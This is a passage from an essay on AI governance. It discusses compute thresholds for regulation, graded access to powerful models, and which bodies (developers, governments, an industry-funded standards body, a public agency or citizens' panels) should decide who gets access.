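Regulators often use the amount of compute used in training to decide which models need special attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Seger calls such thresholds a "terrible proxy" for what a model can do, but likes that they are clear. She also thinks they can reduce concentration, because rich companies would pay for the extra tests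 while smaller developers had room to catch up.

This reply to Howard's worry about licensing is reasonable for now. But smaller models keep matching what the largest models could do a year or so earlier, so a public model below the threshold will eventually have abilities that regulators consider dangerous today. Regulators would then have to restrict that model too or accept that those abilities had become public. Seger also pointed out that the rules required developers to test their models but did not cover what should happen if the tests found something dangerous.

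How long exclusion lasts depends most on whether the restricted capabilities include AI research. A university in Nairobi could still use the best model to build a better one if a graded system withheld only help with cyberattacks and pathogens. But if the system also withheld help with building AI, those with full access would have a permanent advantage. Companies have commercial reasons to restrict that help, as Anthropic's reversed policy illustrates, and they could easily describe the restriction as a safety measure.

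Graded access also stops working once somebody publishes an equally capable model, because anyone who fails the identity check can download that instead. Governments would have to prevent such releases everywhere, which is one reason Bengio wants an agreement that includes China. Otherwise, a restriction only delays access, and it would be more honest to give it an expiry date. Under Stanger's rule, a Kami shuts down unless its community renews it, and the same rule would work well for restrictions. An official who wanted to keep outsiders from a model would have to justify the restriction again each year, with new evidence of what attackers could do.

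### Who would set the grades

Anthropic itself set the first grades for Mythos. A developer knows its model best and can act fastest, but it profits from deciding who its competitors and customers are. The US government's approach is less commercial but no more open. Stanger reports that officials don't intend to publish the rules for early access, which they privately sent to a handful of companies in August.

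In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises Wall Street firms and is funded by them. Laboratories would submit models before release for tests of hacking, biological and deception abilities. Eventually, a model would have to pass these tests before a laboratory could deploy it in the United States.

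Stanger considers this much better than the improvised decisions of 2026 but doesn't trust an overseer funded by the companies it oversees. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its content decisions and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, since a body whose approval the law required would be harder to ignore.

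Bengio would give the job to a public agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, with international oversight. Seger also wants ordinary people to have a say, because most people affected by AI will never develop a model, however open it is. The two ideas could work together. Specialists could measure what a model enables an attacker to do, and a citizens' panel like Taiwan's could judge how much of that risk is worth accepting for wider access.

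A national panel would still represent only that nation's citizens. A doctor in Malawi has no vote in the United States or China, so her interests would count only if an international body gave her government a seat. Such a body would also need the power to inspect models in both countries, and neither has yet agreed to that.
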